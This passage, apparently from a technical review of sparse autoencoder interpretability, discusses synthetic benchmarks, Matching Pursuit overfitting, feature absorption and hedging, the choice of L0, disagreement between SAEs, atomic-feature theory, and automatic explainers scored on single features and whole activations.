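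There is some evidence that the latents contain more information than their F1 suggests. Chanin trained small classifiers, each using up to 16 latents to detect one of the 4,096 features. For almost every SAE, the classifiers were more than 99% accurate, even though MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

However, the feature was on in half of the test inputs, whereas one of these features is ordinarily on about 0.6% of the time. At that rate, a classifier with a 1% error rate both when the feature is on and when it is off would be wrong in more than 60% of its detections. A classifier can therefore be highly accurate on balanced data and still produce many false detections on ordinary activations.

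### How Matching Pursuit fits interference

To measure the effect of superposition, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the 16,384 features and varied the number of dimensions, originally 768, between 256 and 1,536. With random directions, the average feature's closest neighbour has a cosine similarity of about 0.25 in 256 dimensions and 0.11 in 1,536. All the SAEs had 4,096 latents and an L0 of 25. They were trained on about 100 million to 300 million activations, depending on the size of the SAE.

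As overlap increased, explained variance fell for every kind of SAE except Matching Pursuit. Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance, but their MCC and F1 fell.

A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It starts with the whole activation as the residual, the part still to be explained, and repeats three steps:

1. Take the inner product of the residual with every latent's direction.
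2. Select the latent with the largest inner product and add that number to its strength.
3. Subtract the selected latent's contribution from the residual.

This procedure can do much better than an ordinary encoder. In the triangle example from the first section, with features 1 and 2 fully on and the true directions in the dictionary, the correct strengths are (1, 1, 0), but the ordinary encoder gave (0.5, 0.5, 0). Matching Pursuit reaches (0.5, 0.75, 0) after two steps and (0.875, 0.94, 0) after four, and it approaches the correct answer with more steps.

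Matching Pursuit goes wrong when the residual contains something that no latent represents. Suppose features A and X are both on at strength 1 and are perpendicular, but the SAE has a latent only for A. The first step removes A and leaves X. Suppose also that another latent, B, whose feature is off, has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with X, and that no other latent is closer. The next step then selects B at strength 0.3. This improves the reconstruction by removing 9% of the residual's squared length, but B has fired falsely. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold above 0.3 would not fire. Matching Pursuit has no threshold, and the version in the benchmark always takes the same number of steps, even when the residual contains nothing that its latents represent.

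With more overlap, each of these false selections removes more of the residual. If the residual points in a random direction, the best of 4,096 random latents removes about 0.9% of its squared length in 1,536 dimensions, but about 5% in 256. The SAE takes 25 steps, so these reductions add up. Training also seems to make the dictionary itself worse, since MCC, which measures only the directions, fell too.

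Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that more expressive encoders easily overfit in this way, which may be why simple linear encoders are so hard to beat. But FISTA, the per-input solver from the section on new combinations, is also much more expressive than a linear encoder, and Choi and colleagues recovered nearly all their synthetic features by using it throughout training. FISTA penalises every active latent and can reduce a strength back to zero, while Matching Pursuit never removes a latent it has selected. Choi and colleagues also used as many latents as there were features, so their method did not have to use latents to reconstruct features the dictionary had no room for. The overfitting is therefore more likely to come from combining greedy selection that has no stopping rule with a dictionary that is too small than from expressiveness itself.

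The experiment comes close to varying only the overlap, so it is good evidence that overlap causes the divergence between reconstruction and recovery in Matching Pursuit SAEs. It doesn't show how much the overlap contributes to the other SAEs' shortfall, because even in 1,536 dimensions there are more than ten features per dimension, and the correlations, the hierarchy and the shortage of latents remain. Removing the overlap entirely would require 16,384 dimensions.

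### Too few latents

In SynthSAEBench, an SAE has one latent for every four true features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that this is realistic because a language model probably has more features than any SAE has latents. They also argue that having too few latents makes the latents more likely to mix features, and that a good SAE should avoid this. They see imperfect recovery by a narrow SAE as the problem the benchmark is meant to study.

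The scores don't penalize an SAE for the 12,288 features it has no room for, because MCC and F1 average over latents, and a latent can match any of the 16,384 features. The training loss does penalize the SAE for missing those features, since it depends on the whole activation.

An SAE that read the 4,096 most common features perfectly would, by a rough calculation, account for about 25 of the 34 active features. These are slightly stronger than the rest, so they supply about 77% of the variance. Four of the five SAEs in the table explain more than 77%, and Matching Pursuit explains 84%. They can only do this by using their latents to reconstruct parts of features they aren't supposed to represent.

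Matryoshka's explained variance of 0.779 is close to what a perfect set of 4,096 detectors would achieve, so its reconstruction isn't as poor as it looks. In this benchmark, an SAE that reconstructs much better than that must be mixing features. But an explained variance near 0.77 doesn't show that an SAE is good, since the standard SAE reaches 0.765 and recovers features badly.

If real models have far more features than SAEs have latents, the narrow SAE is a fair test of how SAEs perform in practice, but it is a poor test of whether superposition alone makes them fail. All the SAEs in the benchmark's main comparison had 4,096 latents, so their results can't separate the effect of superposition from the effect of having too few latents.

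The experiments of Choi and colleagues help here, because their SAEs had exactly as many latents as there were features. In 768 dimensions with 3,072 equally common features, the directions learned by TopK SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 with the true ones. With 9,216 features, the similarity was 0.23. A shortage of latents is therefore not necessary for failure. (In yet another synthetic test, three of four SAE types recovered only 7 to 9% of the features.)

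Stronger overlap between pairs of features can't explain this collapse either. Going from 3,072 to 9,216 random directions raises the average feature's similarity to its closest neighbour only from about 0.135 to 0.145. Frequency changes more, since each feature fires a third as often and the SAE therefore trains on fewer examples of it. Unequal frequencies can have a similar effect. When Choi and colleagues made some of the 3,072 features much more common than others, the similarity between learned and true features dropped to 0.76 for TopK SAEs and from 0.98 to 0.33 for standard ones. But FISTA-based training succeeded on the same data, so there were enough examples for a better method to recover the features.

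### Whether the results carry over to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that performance on their benchmark transfers to SAEs trained on language models. As evidence, they list five patterns that researchers had already seen in such SAEs and that also appear in the synthetic results:

- Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench, the usual set of tests for language-model SAEs, despite reconstructing poorly.
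- Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do badly on SAEBench.
- SAEs do worse than supervised probes.
- Raising L0 increases recall and reduces precision.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

Reproducing known patterns is weaker evidence than predicting new ones. The generator has many settings, including the number of features, their frequencies, the correlations and the hierarchy. Nobody knows the right values for a language model, and someone who knows which patterns they want can choose values that produce them, even unintentionally. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso partly address this concern by varying many of the settings. In nearly every version, Matryoshka remained best at recovery and Matching Pursuit at reconstruction. One exception was a version in which firing strengths varied widely, where the standard SAE had the highest MCC.

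Two of the five patterns would appear under almost any assumptions. Nearly every detector gains recall and loses precision when it fires more often, and a method that uses labels usually beats one that doesn't. The match on probing is loose because Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers trained on many SAE latents with classifiers trained on raw activations, whereas the benchmark scores latents one at a time.

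The ranking of the SAE types is better evidence, because it could easily have come out differently. It is still limited by the language-model tests, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider too noisy to detect small improvements.

They also argue, more modestly, that the benchmark is a minimum requirement. SAEs assume that activations are sums of feature directions, and the benchmark makes this true by design, so an SAE that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model. This answers people who blame all SAE failures on nonlinear features. But it assumes that the synthetic data is easier than real data in every way that matters. If a language model's features overlapped less, or had less troublesome correlations, an SAE could fail the benchmark and still work on the model.

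The Matching Pursuit result could provide the missing kind of test. If Matching Pursuit SAEs exploit overlap, they should have a larger reconstruction advantage and less accurate latents in narrow language models than in wide ones trained on the same text. Researchers can't measure the overlap in those models directly, but they could compare models of different widths and check the latents against labelled concepts.

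## Feature splitting, absorption and mixing

An SAE latent can look clean on the texts where it fires most strongly and still miss cases of its concept or include part of another concept. Experimenters have reproduced the main faults with perpendicular feature directions, so these faults can occur without superposition. They arise because some features often occur together and the training loss rewards only reconstruction and sparsity. Superposition contributes indirectly, by letting a model store more features than an SAE has latents.

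### One latent becomes several

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic described feature splitting in 2023. A concept that has one latent in a small SAE often has several more specific latents in a larger one. For example, a latent for mathematics may split into latents for algebra and geometry.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simple case of feature splitting in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of SAEs trained on its Gemma 2 models. One SAE with about 16,000 latents had separate latents for tokens starting with lower-case "l" and capital "L", rather than one for both. To detect such splits, they trained a classifier on the best latent for a concept, then on the best two, and so on, and looked for jumps in F1 of more than 0.03. For L, the second latent added about 0.08, and each later one less than 0.01.

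When a concept is split between two latents, treating one of them as the whole concept is misleading. A simple fix is to count the concept as present if either latent fires. This fails when some cases of the concept instead activate latents that nobody would think to check.

### Why a general latent goes silent

In feature absorption, a latent for a general concept stays silent on some cases because a more specific latent already supplies the general direction. Take the features "starts with S" and "the word short", and give them perpendicular directions a_S and a_short of length one. Whenever the second feature is on, the first is on too. An SAE with two latents can reconstruct these inputs perfectly in two ways:

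| Input | Activation | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another S word | a_S | General latent fires | General latent fires |
| "Short" | a_S + a_short | Both latents fire | Only the specific latent fires |

With absorption, the specific latent's decoder direction is a_S + a_short, so it can rebuild the activation for "short" by itself. The general latent's encoder weights become a_S − a_short, so its reading is 1 for other S words and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short".

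Since both solutions reconstruct perfectly, the sparsity penalty decides between them. Separate latents need two activations for "short", and absorption needs one. Absorption still has the lower penalty if training fixes every decoder direction at length one, because the specific latent then fires at √2, or about 1.41, while the separate latents' activations total 2. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but absorption frees one of its limited number of active latents for something else. Chanin and colleagues also prove that reconstruction stays perfect and the penalty keeps falling as the specific latent takes over more of the general direction, so the process doesn't stop at partial absorption.

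They confirmed this by training an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature fired only together with another, the SAE learned the absorption solution for that pair and still recovered the other two. Because the features were perpendicular and the SAE had as many latents as features, neither overlap nor a shortage of latents can explain the absorption.

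Absorption can also be partial. When the general feature's strength varied a little, its latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 if the specific feature was also on, and did not fire if the general feature's strength fell to 0.75. When the specific feature occurred alone 5% of the time, the general latent still dropped to 0.67 whenever both features were on. A general latent can therefore fire at the right time but much too weakly for its feature's strength.

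### "Short" and the letter S

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model by prompting Gemma-2-2B for the first letter of single tokens. They trained a linear probe for each letter and compared it with the SAE latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

In one layer-3 SAE, latent 6510 seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81 and activations that fit that description well. But it didn't fire on "short", although the probe classified that token correctly and the model could output its first letter. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fired instead.

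Latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 did on other words, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, and no other latent had a comparable effect. Once the researchers had removed the S direction from latent 1085, setting the latent to zero had no significant effect. The model was evidently getting the first letter of "short" from the S component of a latent that anyone would label "short".

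They define the absorption rate as the number of such cases divided by the number of tokens that the probe classifies correctly for the letter. A case counts only if none of the main latents for the letter activate and a single other latent has by far the largest effect on the answer. This excludes partial absorption and cases shared among several latents, so the rate probably underestimates the problem. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in sparser ones.

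Later measurements are mostly consistent with this. Shi and colleagues report that increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 worsened absorption on SAEBench for every kind of SAE except Matryoshka. More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than ones trained on 500 million.

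### Two features in one latent

Absorption happens when both features have latents. If only one does, the usual fault is hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied this with SAEs that had a single latent, using data with two perpendicular features. In one version, the first feature was on 25% of the time, and the second was on only when the first was, in a fifth of those cases. An ideal latent would represent only the first feature, but the trained latent included about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first.

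We can derive that fraction from the reconstruction loss, assuming the latent uses the same direction to encode and decode. If it points exactly along the first feature, it leaves an error of 1 whenever the second is on, which averages to 0.05. The direction with the smallest average error includes 0.236 of the second feature for each unit of the first, and it lowers the average to 0.038. It slightly increases the error when the first feature is on alone, but reduces it by more when both are on. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this mixing, because the mixed latent fires on the same inputs as a clean one.

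This mixing can also happen when neither feature implies the other. When the two features tended to occur together, the latent mixed them unless the sparsity penalty was strong enough. When they tended not to occur together, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature. This is probably because the SAE's constant term supplies an average amount of the missing feature on every input, and the latent subtracts some when that feature is less likely. In a language model, a latent for French poetry could therefore include a negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

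To look for hedging in real models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old latent had included part of a new latent's feature, it should now lose that part. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, beyond what random directions would produce. In Gemma-2-2B, this movement was much larger for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still present at 65,536. One added latent came to represent links to stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most represented "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in such links.

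Making an SAE wider therefore reduces hedging but tends to increase absorption. Matryoshka SAEs have the same trade-off within a single SAE. Their nested design discourages absorption, but each inner group is in effect a narrow SAE and hedges like one. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to a general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it, so the two can offset each other. In a small synthetic example, they nearly cancelled when the inner group had a quarter of the outer group's weight in the loss. In Gemma-2-2B, giving each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved sparse probing over both ordinary SAEs and standard Matryoshka SAEs. No single weight is right for every pair of features, though, so some hedging and absorption remain.

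### The wrong number of active latents

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few of them can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0, the average number of latents active per input, has a correct value, which is the average number of features actually active per input. Most researchers instead treat L0 as a tradeoff between sparsity and reconstruction.

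Their smallest example has five perpendicular features, each on 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. The first feature tends to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. Another SAE, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct solution, but training moved it away, and the latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first.

In a larger example with 50 perpendicular features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0 of 5 had an error of 4.88. With only five active latents, the correct SAE leaves out about six features on a typical input, whereas mixed latents can reconstruct part of what is missing. Anyone who chose between these SAEs by reconstruction error at equal sparsity would therefore reject the correct one.

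Too high an L0 also caused mixing but left many latents correct, whereas too low an L0 affected every latent. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and gradually fell to 11 learned the right features, but one that started at 2 kept many wrong directions even after its L0 reached 11.

The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for a sign of mixing in the decoder. Latents that contain parts of the same features have more similar directions. In the synthetic data, the average similarity between latents was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers using 16 latents also performed best at around that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so by this measure they would be too sparse.

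The value of 200 is only a rough guide. For one Gemma layer, the similarity hardly changed over a wide range of L0, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the check mainly to rule out values that are clearly too low. They also suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. The best value also depends on the test. In the first-letter experiments, single latents did best with an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. Splitting a concept lowers the score on a test of single latents, but a classifier with 16 latents can combine the parts.

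Absorption further complicates the choice of how many latents should be active, because an SAE can use one latent to represent two active features. This would explain why some SAEs in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark did better with 20 active latents than with 25.

### Different starting weights

Agreement between SAEs is one sign that they have found a model's true features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured this agreement in SAEs trained on the same data in the same order, with only their random starting weights differing. They paired latents across SAEs one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

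SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. SAEs with about 33,000 latents trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M shared 42%. Even when one Pythia SAE was compared with eight others, about 35% of its latents matched nothing in any of them.

Many of these unmatched latents had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description predicted its firing well. Its partner in the second SAE, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. On average, though, unmatched latents were harder to describe than shared ones.

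How much SAEs agree depends on how they are trained. Agreement fell with more latents or a higher L0 and rose with longer training. SAEs with the older strength penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of smaller SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents shared. In Gemma-2-2B, Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. The share of latents with a strict match rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to its final level at 5 million. Too little training therefore explains some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it, since the Pythia SAEs were trained on 8 billion tokens.

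The unmatched latents may matter less than their number suggests. Ghosh and colleagues report that Gerasimov and colleagues found these latents contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and lie in small subspaces that recur across SAEs. Two SAEs could then represent the same subspace but divide it into different directions, which would preserve the information but not the meaning of any single latent.

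### Atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, who also proved the limits on linear probes described earlier, argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) that true features exist and that larger SAEs find more of them. They assume that every activation is a sum, with non-negative weights, of at most K directions from a fixed dictionary of M, and that no two such sums give the same activation. They call these M directions atomic features.

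Their first theorem gives conditions under which such a dictionary is unique. If the inputs include every combination of K features, at a wide enough range of strengths, no other dictionary can describe all the activations exactly with fewer than K active features at a time. A dictionary with fewer than M features must use at least 2K at a time on some inputs to describe them exactly. The only dictionary with the same M and K that describes them exactly is the original one, apart from the order of its features.

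They illustrate this with a person who has a small vocabulary and usually sees a tree beside a sidewalk. Using one word for the pair would save vocabulary, but describing a tree alone would then require a second word to cancel the sidewalk. Separate words are better if trees and sidewalks also appear apart.

Absorption shows why the condition on combinations matters. "Short" never occurs without "starts with S", so a merged direction never needs correcting. In the two-feature example, absorption gives a dictionary of the same size that never needs more than one active latent, whereas the original sometimes needs two. The theorem doesn't rule out this dictionary, because the condition isn't met.

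The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers SAEs with fewer than M latents. If the number of active latents is right and the reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible, the SAE recovers every feature that is common enough. A feature is common enough if its frequency exceeds some constant times the combined frequency of the features that wouldn't fit if the SAE kept only the most common ones. Missing such a feature would cause more error than leaving out all the rare ones. As an SAE grows, fewer features are left out, so it should keep the common features it already has and add rarer ones.

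This guarantee is weak for realistic sizes. A feature's frequency can't exceed 1, so the theorem covers no features unless the combined frequency of the left-out features is low. In the synthetic benchmark from the previous section, an SAE with 4,096 latents leaves out about nine active features per input, and the most common feature is active only 40% of the time. The theorem would guarantee nothing there unless its constant were below about 0.04. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs recovered far more features in simulations than the theorem guarantees, so the evidence for their claim is mostly experimental.

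They also prove a version for general and specific features, which assumes that the specific feature can be stronger than the general one. Full absorption then fails because the general latent would have to fire at the general feature's strength minus the specific feature's, and a latent can't be negative. Much of the disagreement about absorption depends on whether real features vary in this way, which is an open question.

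### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which each turn a whole text into one vector, mainly for search and comparison. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on embeddings of 90 million texts.

The theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE should have matches in every larger one. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of latent directions for the Gemini model and 69% for the Nemotron model had a match in all five larger SAEs. Matching latents by when they fired, instead of by direction, gave 60% and 66%.

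SAEs trained on different data should also share the features that are common in both datasets. Between 26% and 59% of their directions matched, depending on the pair of datasets. With principal component analysis, which also learns directions from data, at most 15% matched, and usually close to none.

These matches are far too close to be accidental, since two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 and the researchers required at least 0.7. But a match at 0.7 doesn't mean that either latent is clean, because about half of one direction's squared length can be perpendicular to the other. The hedged latent in the earlier example has a similarity of 0.97 with its main feature, so it would pass. If the second feature accompanied the first three times out of four, the best latent would contain 85% as much of the second as of the first and would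 still pass, at 0.76. Matching directions would also miss absorption, because the general latent's decoder direction stays correct even when the latent fails to activate.

The results also conflict less with the 30% found by Paulo and Belrose than they appear to. Their test also required encoder directions to match, and it compared two large SAEs, which agree less than small ones. A latent from a small SAE also has up to 32 times as many possible matches in the largest SAE.

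The most surprising prediction is that general features lost through splitting should return in large enough SAEs. To test it, Peng and colleagues used the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the classification of species. On average, SAEs recovered every level of these hierarchies best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. The prefix "a" in the Gemini model is a clear example. The table gives the share of inputs with each two-letter prefix on which the best latent for "a" fired:

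| SAE latents | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At the middle size, the SAE had separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as", and each latent's direction included some of the direction for "a", as with the "short" latent. At the largest size, the SAE had a latent for "a" that fired on nearly all the words, as well as separate latents for the longer prefixes.

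The apparent effect of width may be partly due to the number of active latents. The SAEs with 512 and 2,048 latents had 32 active at a time, while the largest had 128. When Peng and colleagues raised this number to 128 in the smaller SAEs, the dip at middle sizes disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too strict a limit on active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso similarly argue that most SAEs are too sparse.

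The theory has not had a comparable test on the residual stream, the source of most evidence for absorption. An embedding summarises a whole text, while a residual-stream activation belongs to one token and also carries information the model uses to predict the next token. In Gemma's residual stream, absorption was still getting worse at 65,000 latents. It could decrease in larger SAEs with a higher L0, but so far this is a prediction.

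### Moving a tool from one SAE to another

Suppose someone labels the latents of one SAE, trains a classifier on them or chooses a steering direction, then switches to another SAE for the same model. They first need to find which latents in the two SAEs correspond, because the order of latents is arbitrary.

If the results of Paulo and Belrose are typical, most labels from a large SAE can't be reliably transferred to a new one, and it would be safer to label the new SAE from scratch. If Peng and colleagues are right, labels for common features should carry over after matching, especially from a small SAE to a larger one, but labels for rare features often won't. For language-model activations, it is safer to assume that most labels from a large SAE won't transfer reliably until someone has checked the particular pair of SAEs.

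A classifier that uses several latents is more fragile than a label. If each latent independently had a 70% chance of a match, all 16 latents in a classifier would match only 0.3% of the time. The real chance is probably higher because useful latents tend to represent common features, but retraining the classifier is still better if labelled data is available. A linear probe on the raw activations avoids the problem because it doesn't use an SAE.

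A steering direction doesn't need a new SAE either, because it is a vector in the model's own activation space. Replacing it with its match from another SAE is riskier. If their cosine similarity is 0.7, steering with the match at the same strength moves the activation only 0.7 as far along the original direction, and about as far along a perpendicular one. The original direction may also combine several features. For example, steering with the "short" latent also adds "starts with S", and an SAE that separates the two features would show both changes.

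Even under the atomic theory, matching directions are not enough to show that a label still holds. A better check is to run both SAEs on the same labelled texts and compare when the matched latents fire, including on cases like "short" that a list of top examples might omit.

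## Automatic explainers trained on single features and given whole activations

Language models write most of the labels on SAE latents, because 131,000 latents are too many to describe by hand. The first explainers used text on which a neuron or latent fired. Newer ones take a direction as input and describe it without any text. Researchers usually train them on SAE latents, which are supposed to have one meaning each, but they also accept a whole activation, in which many features are active at once.

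### Explain, simulate and compare

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set out what became the standard method:

1. Run a large amount of text through the model and collect the passages on which a neuron fires most strongly.
2. Show these passages to an explainer, along with the neuron's activation on each token, and ask for a short description.
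3. Give only the description to another language model, the simulator, and have it predict the neuron's activation on each token of some text.
4. Score the description by the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to describe every neuron in GPT-2 and score the descriptions. A score of 1 means that predictions made from the description rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation, and a score near 0 means that the description doesn't help predict it. OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly, and the researchers noticed that many were too broad.

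The explanations were poor partly because no short description fits a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. This was one reason researchers applied the method to SAE latents instead. But the method itself also has a weakness, because it starts from the strongest activations.

### How top examples hide a second meaning

Suppose a neuron fires at strength 10 on feature A and at strength 4 on feature B, and each feature is on for 1% of tokens. The strongest examples all show A, so the explainer describes only A. A simulator that applies this description perfectly gets a correlation of 0.93, even though the description misses half of the neuron's firings. Correlation gives the most weight to the largest activations, which are also the ones the explainer was given.

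Researchers knew about a related problem before automatic explainers existed. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of 25 neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences in a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those in Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those in novels described people taking things out of pockets and bags. Each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

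Combining the datasets might not have revealed the problem. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the top ten activations from pairs of datasets and found that the ranges didn't overlap 62% of the time. In those cases, one dataset would have supplied the entire combined top ten.

Two annotators both found a pattern in the top sentences for 82% of random directions in BERT and 80% of its neurons, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. This would happen with or without superposition. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents a feature. SAEs trained on near-random models can also get high explanation scores.

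Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, proposed a stricter test. If a description names a concept, the neuron should fire on all texts that refer to the concept and on no others, and changing the neuron should change how the model handles the concept. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates on this test, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the named concepts.

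One remedy is to show the explainer weaker activations too. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) sample 100 examples from across a feature's whole range of activations. They trace each example to the earlier features and attention heads that caused the feature to fire. They then group examples with similar causes, have the explainer describe each group separately, and combine the descriptions. Two meanings that activate the feature through different earlier components should end up in different groups, even if one never produces a top activation.

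### Testing several descriptions of one latent

*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a team of language-model agents to test descriptions by experiment. One agent proposes four descriptions of a latent. For each, the system writes a text that should activate the latent, runs it through the model, and accepts, rejects or revises the description. If several descriptions survive, the final label includes them all. One unit in Qwen3-4B responded to the word "amnesty" and also to "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", but not to "Amsterdam" or "hamster".

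Han and colleagues compared these labels with ones GPT-5 wrote from the same top examples using the method of Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE latents and their descriptions. They scored both sets on predictive and generative accuracy. Predictive accuracy is the usual correlation with a simulator. Generative accuracy is the share of new sentences, written from the description alone, that make the latent fire at more than half its highest recorded strength. Averaged over three models and four layers of each, SAGE raised generative accuracy from 0.30 to 0.59, but predictive accuracy only from 0.64 to 0.71.

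A description can predict a latent's activations on existing text fairly well and still be a poor guide to what triggers it. Neuronpedia described one latent as detecting contractions with "n't", but in tests it fired on "can't" and not on "won't" or "don't". The sample was small, at ten latents per layer.

Neither score directly measures whether SAGE finds second meanings, and generative accuracy can even be lower when a description correctly includes one. In the example with features A and B, sentences about B activate the neuron at 40% of its maximum, so they all count as failures. A description of both features would therefore score worse than a description of A alone.

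### Training a model to describe directions

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained explainers on single features and tested them on mixtures. To explain Llama-3.1-8B, they took latents from its public SAEs, which have about 131,000 latents per layer, and paired them with descriptions from Neuronpedia. They inserted each latent's direction into the explainer's prompt in place of a word's embedding, asked what it meant, and trained the explainer to reply with the description.

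The explainers included the target model itself, Llama-3.1-8B, as well as Qwen3-8B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B. The last two needed a projection, a learned linear map from the target model's activation space to the explainer's.

They then tested the explainers on three kinds of vector:

- **Held-out features**, the directions of 1,550 latents that were not used in training.
- **Whole activations** from the residual stream, taken from ordinary web text.
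- **Activation differences** between paired prompts, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of".

Nobody has a correct description of a whole activation, so Li and colleagues extended the simulator score to any vector v. They treat v as a direction and measure its "activation" on a token as the inner product of v with the model's activation there. The simulator predicts these values from the description, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values, multiplied by 100. A description of a whole activation scores well if it predicts which other tokens have similar activations, even if it doesn't list everything the activation contains.

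Li and colleagues used two baselines for all three kinds of vector. The first, SelfIE (Chen and colleagues, 2024), puts the vector in place of a word in a prompt and asks a copy of the target model, not trained as an explainer, what the word means. Li and colleagues inserted each vector at five strengths and kept the best description. The second, the nearest-neighbour baseline, finds the training latent with the largest inner product with v and reuses its description.

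| Explainer | Held-out features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (explains itself) | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| SelfIE, no training | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
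| Nearest neighbour | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Neuronpedia's own labels | 43.3 | – | – |

On held-out features, the trained explainers score similarly. Qwen3-8B reaches 90% of the score that Llama-3.1-8B gets for explaining itself, and the 70B model with a random projection reaches 88%. On whole activations, those figures fall to 42% and 25%. Testing these explainers only on clean features would therefore greatly underestimate the differences between them.

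The scores are comparable only within a column because each column uses different target vectors, so the rise from 45.1 to 49.7 doesn't mean that Llama-3.1-8B explains whole activations better than single features. SelfIE scores 43.3 on whole activations without training, so training adds 6.4 points there, compared with 8.7 on features and 11 on differences. Qwen3-8B and both versions of the 70B model score below SelfIE on whole activations despite their training.

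Li and colleagues also trained explainers on 0.8% of the features. Llama-3.1-8B reached 89% of its final score on whole activations, but only 80% of its final score on held-out features. This again suggests that much of its success with whole activations comes from being the same model as the target, or nearly the same, rather than from what it learned about single features.

### Why mixed vectors are harder

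The two versions of the 70B explainer differ only in how the projection starts. In one, it starts from random values and learns only from single-feature directions. In the other, Li and colleagues first trained it to match the two models' activations on ordinary text. This raised the score by 14% on held-out features, by a factor of 2.7 on whole activations, and by a factor of 1.7 on differences. They conclude that explainers work better when their activations are more closely aligned with the target's.

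This result doesn't show that overlap is the problem, because the random projection could have failed even if every feature were perpendicular to the rest. Whole activations differ from SAE directions in length and in the components they share with nearly all other activations, and the projection had never been given inputs like them.

An accurate description can also score low because it names only some of the features in a vector, even if those features don't overlap. Suppose v is the sum of k perpendicular features that vary independently with equal variance. If a description correctly names n of them and the simulator is perfect, the correlation is √(n/k). Naming one feature out of ten gives 0.32, and naming five gives 0.71.

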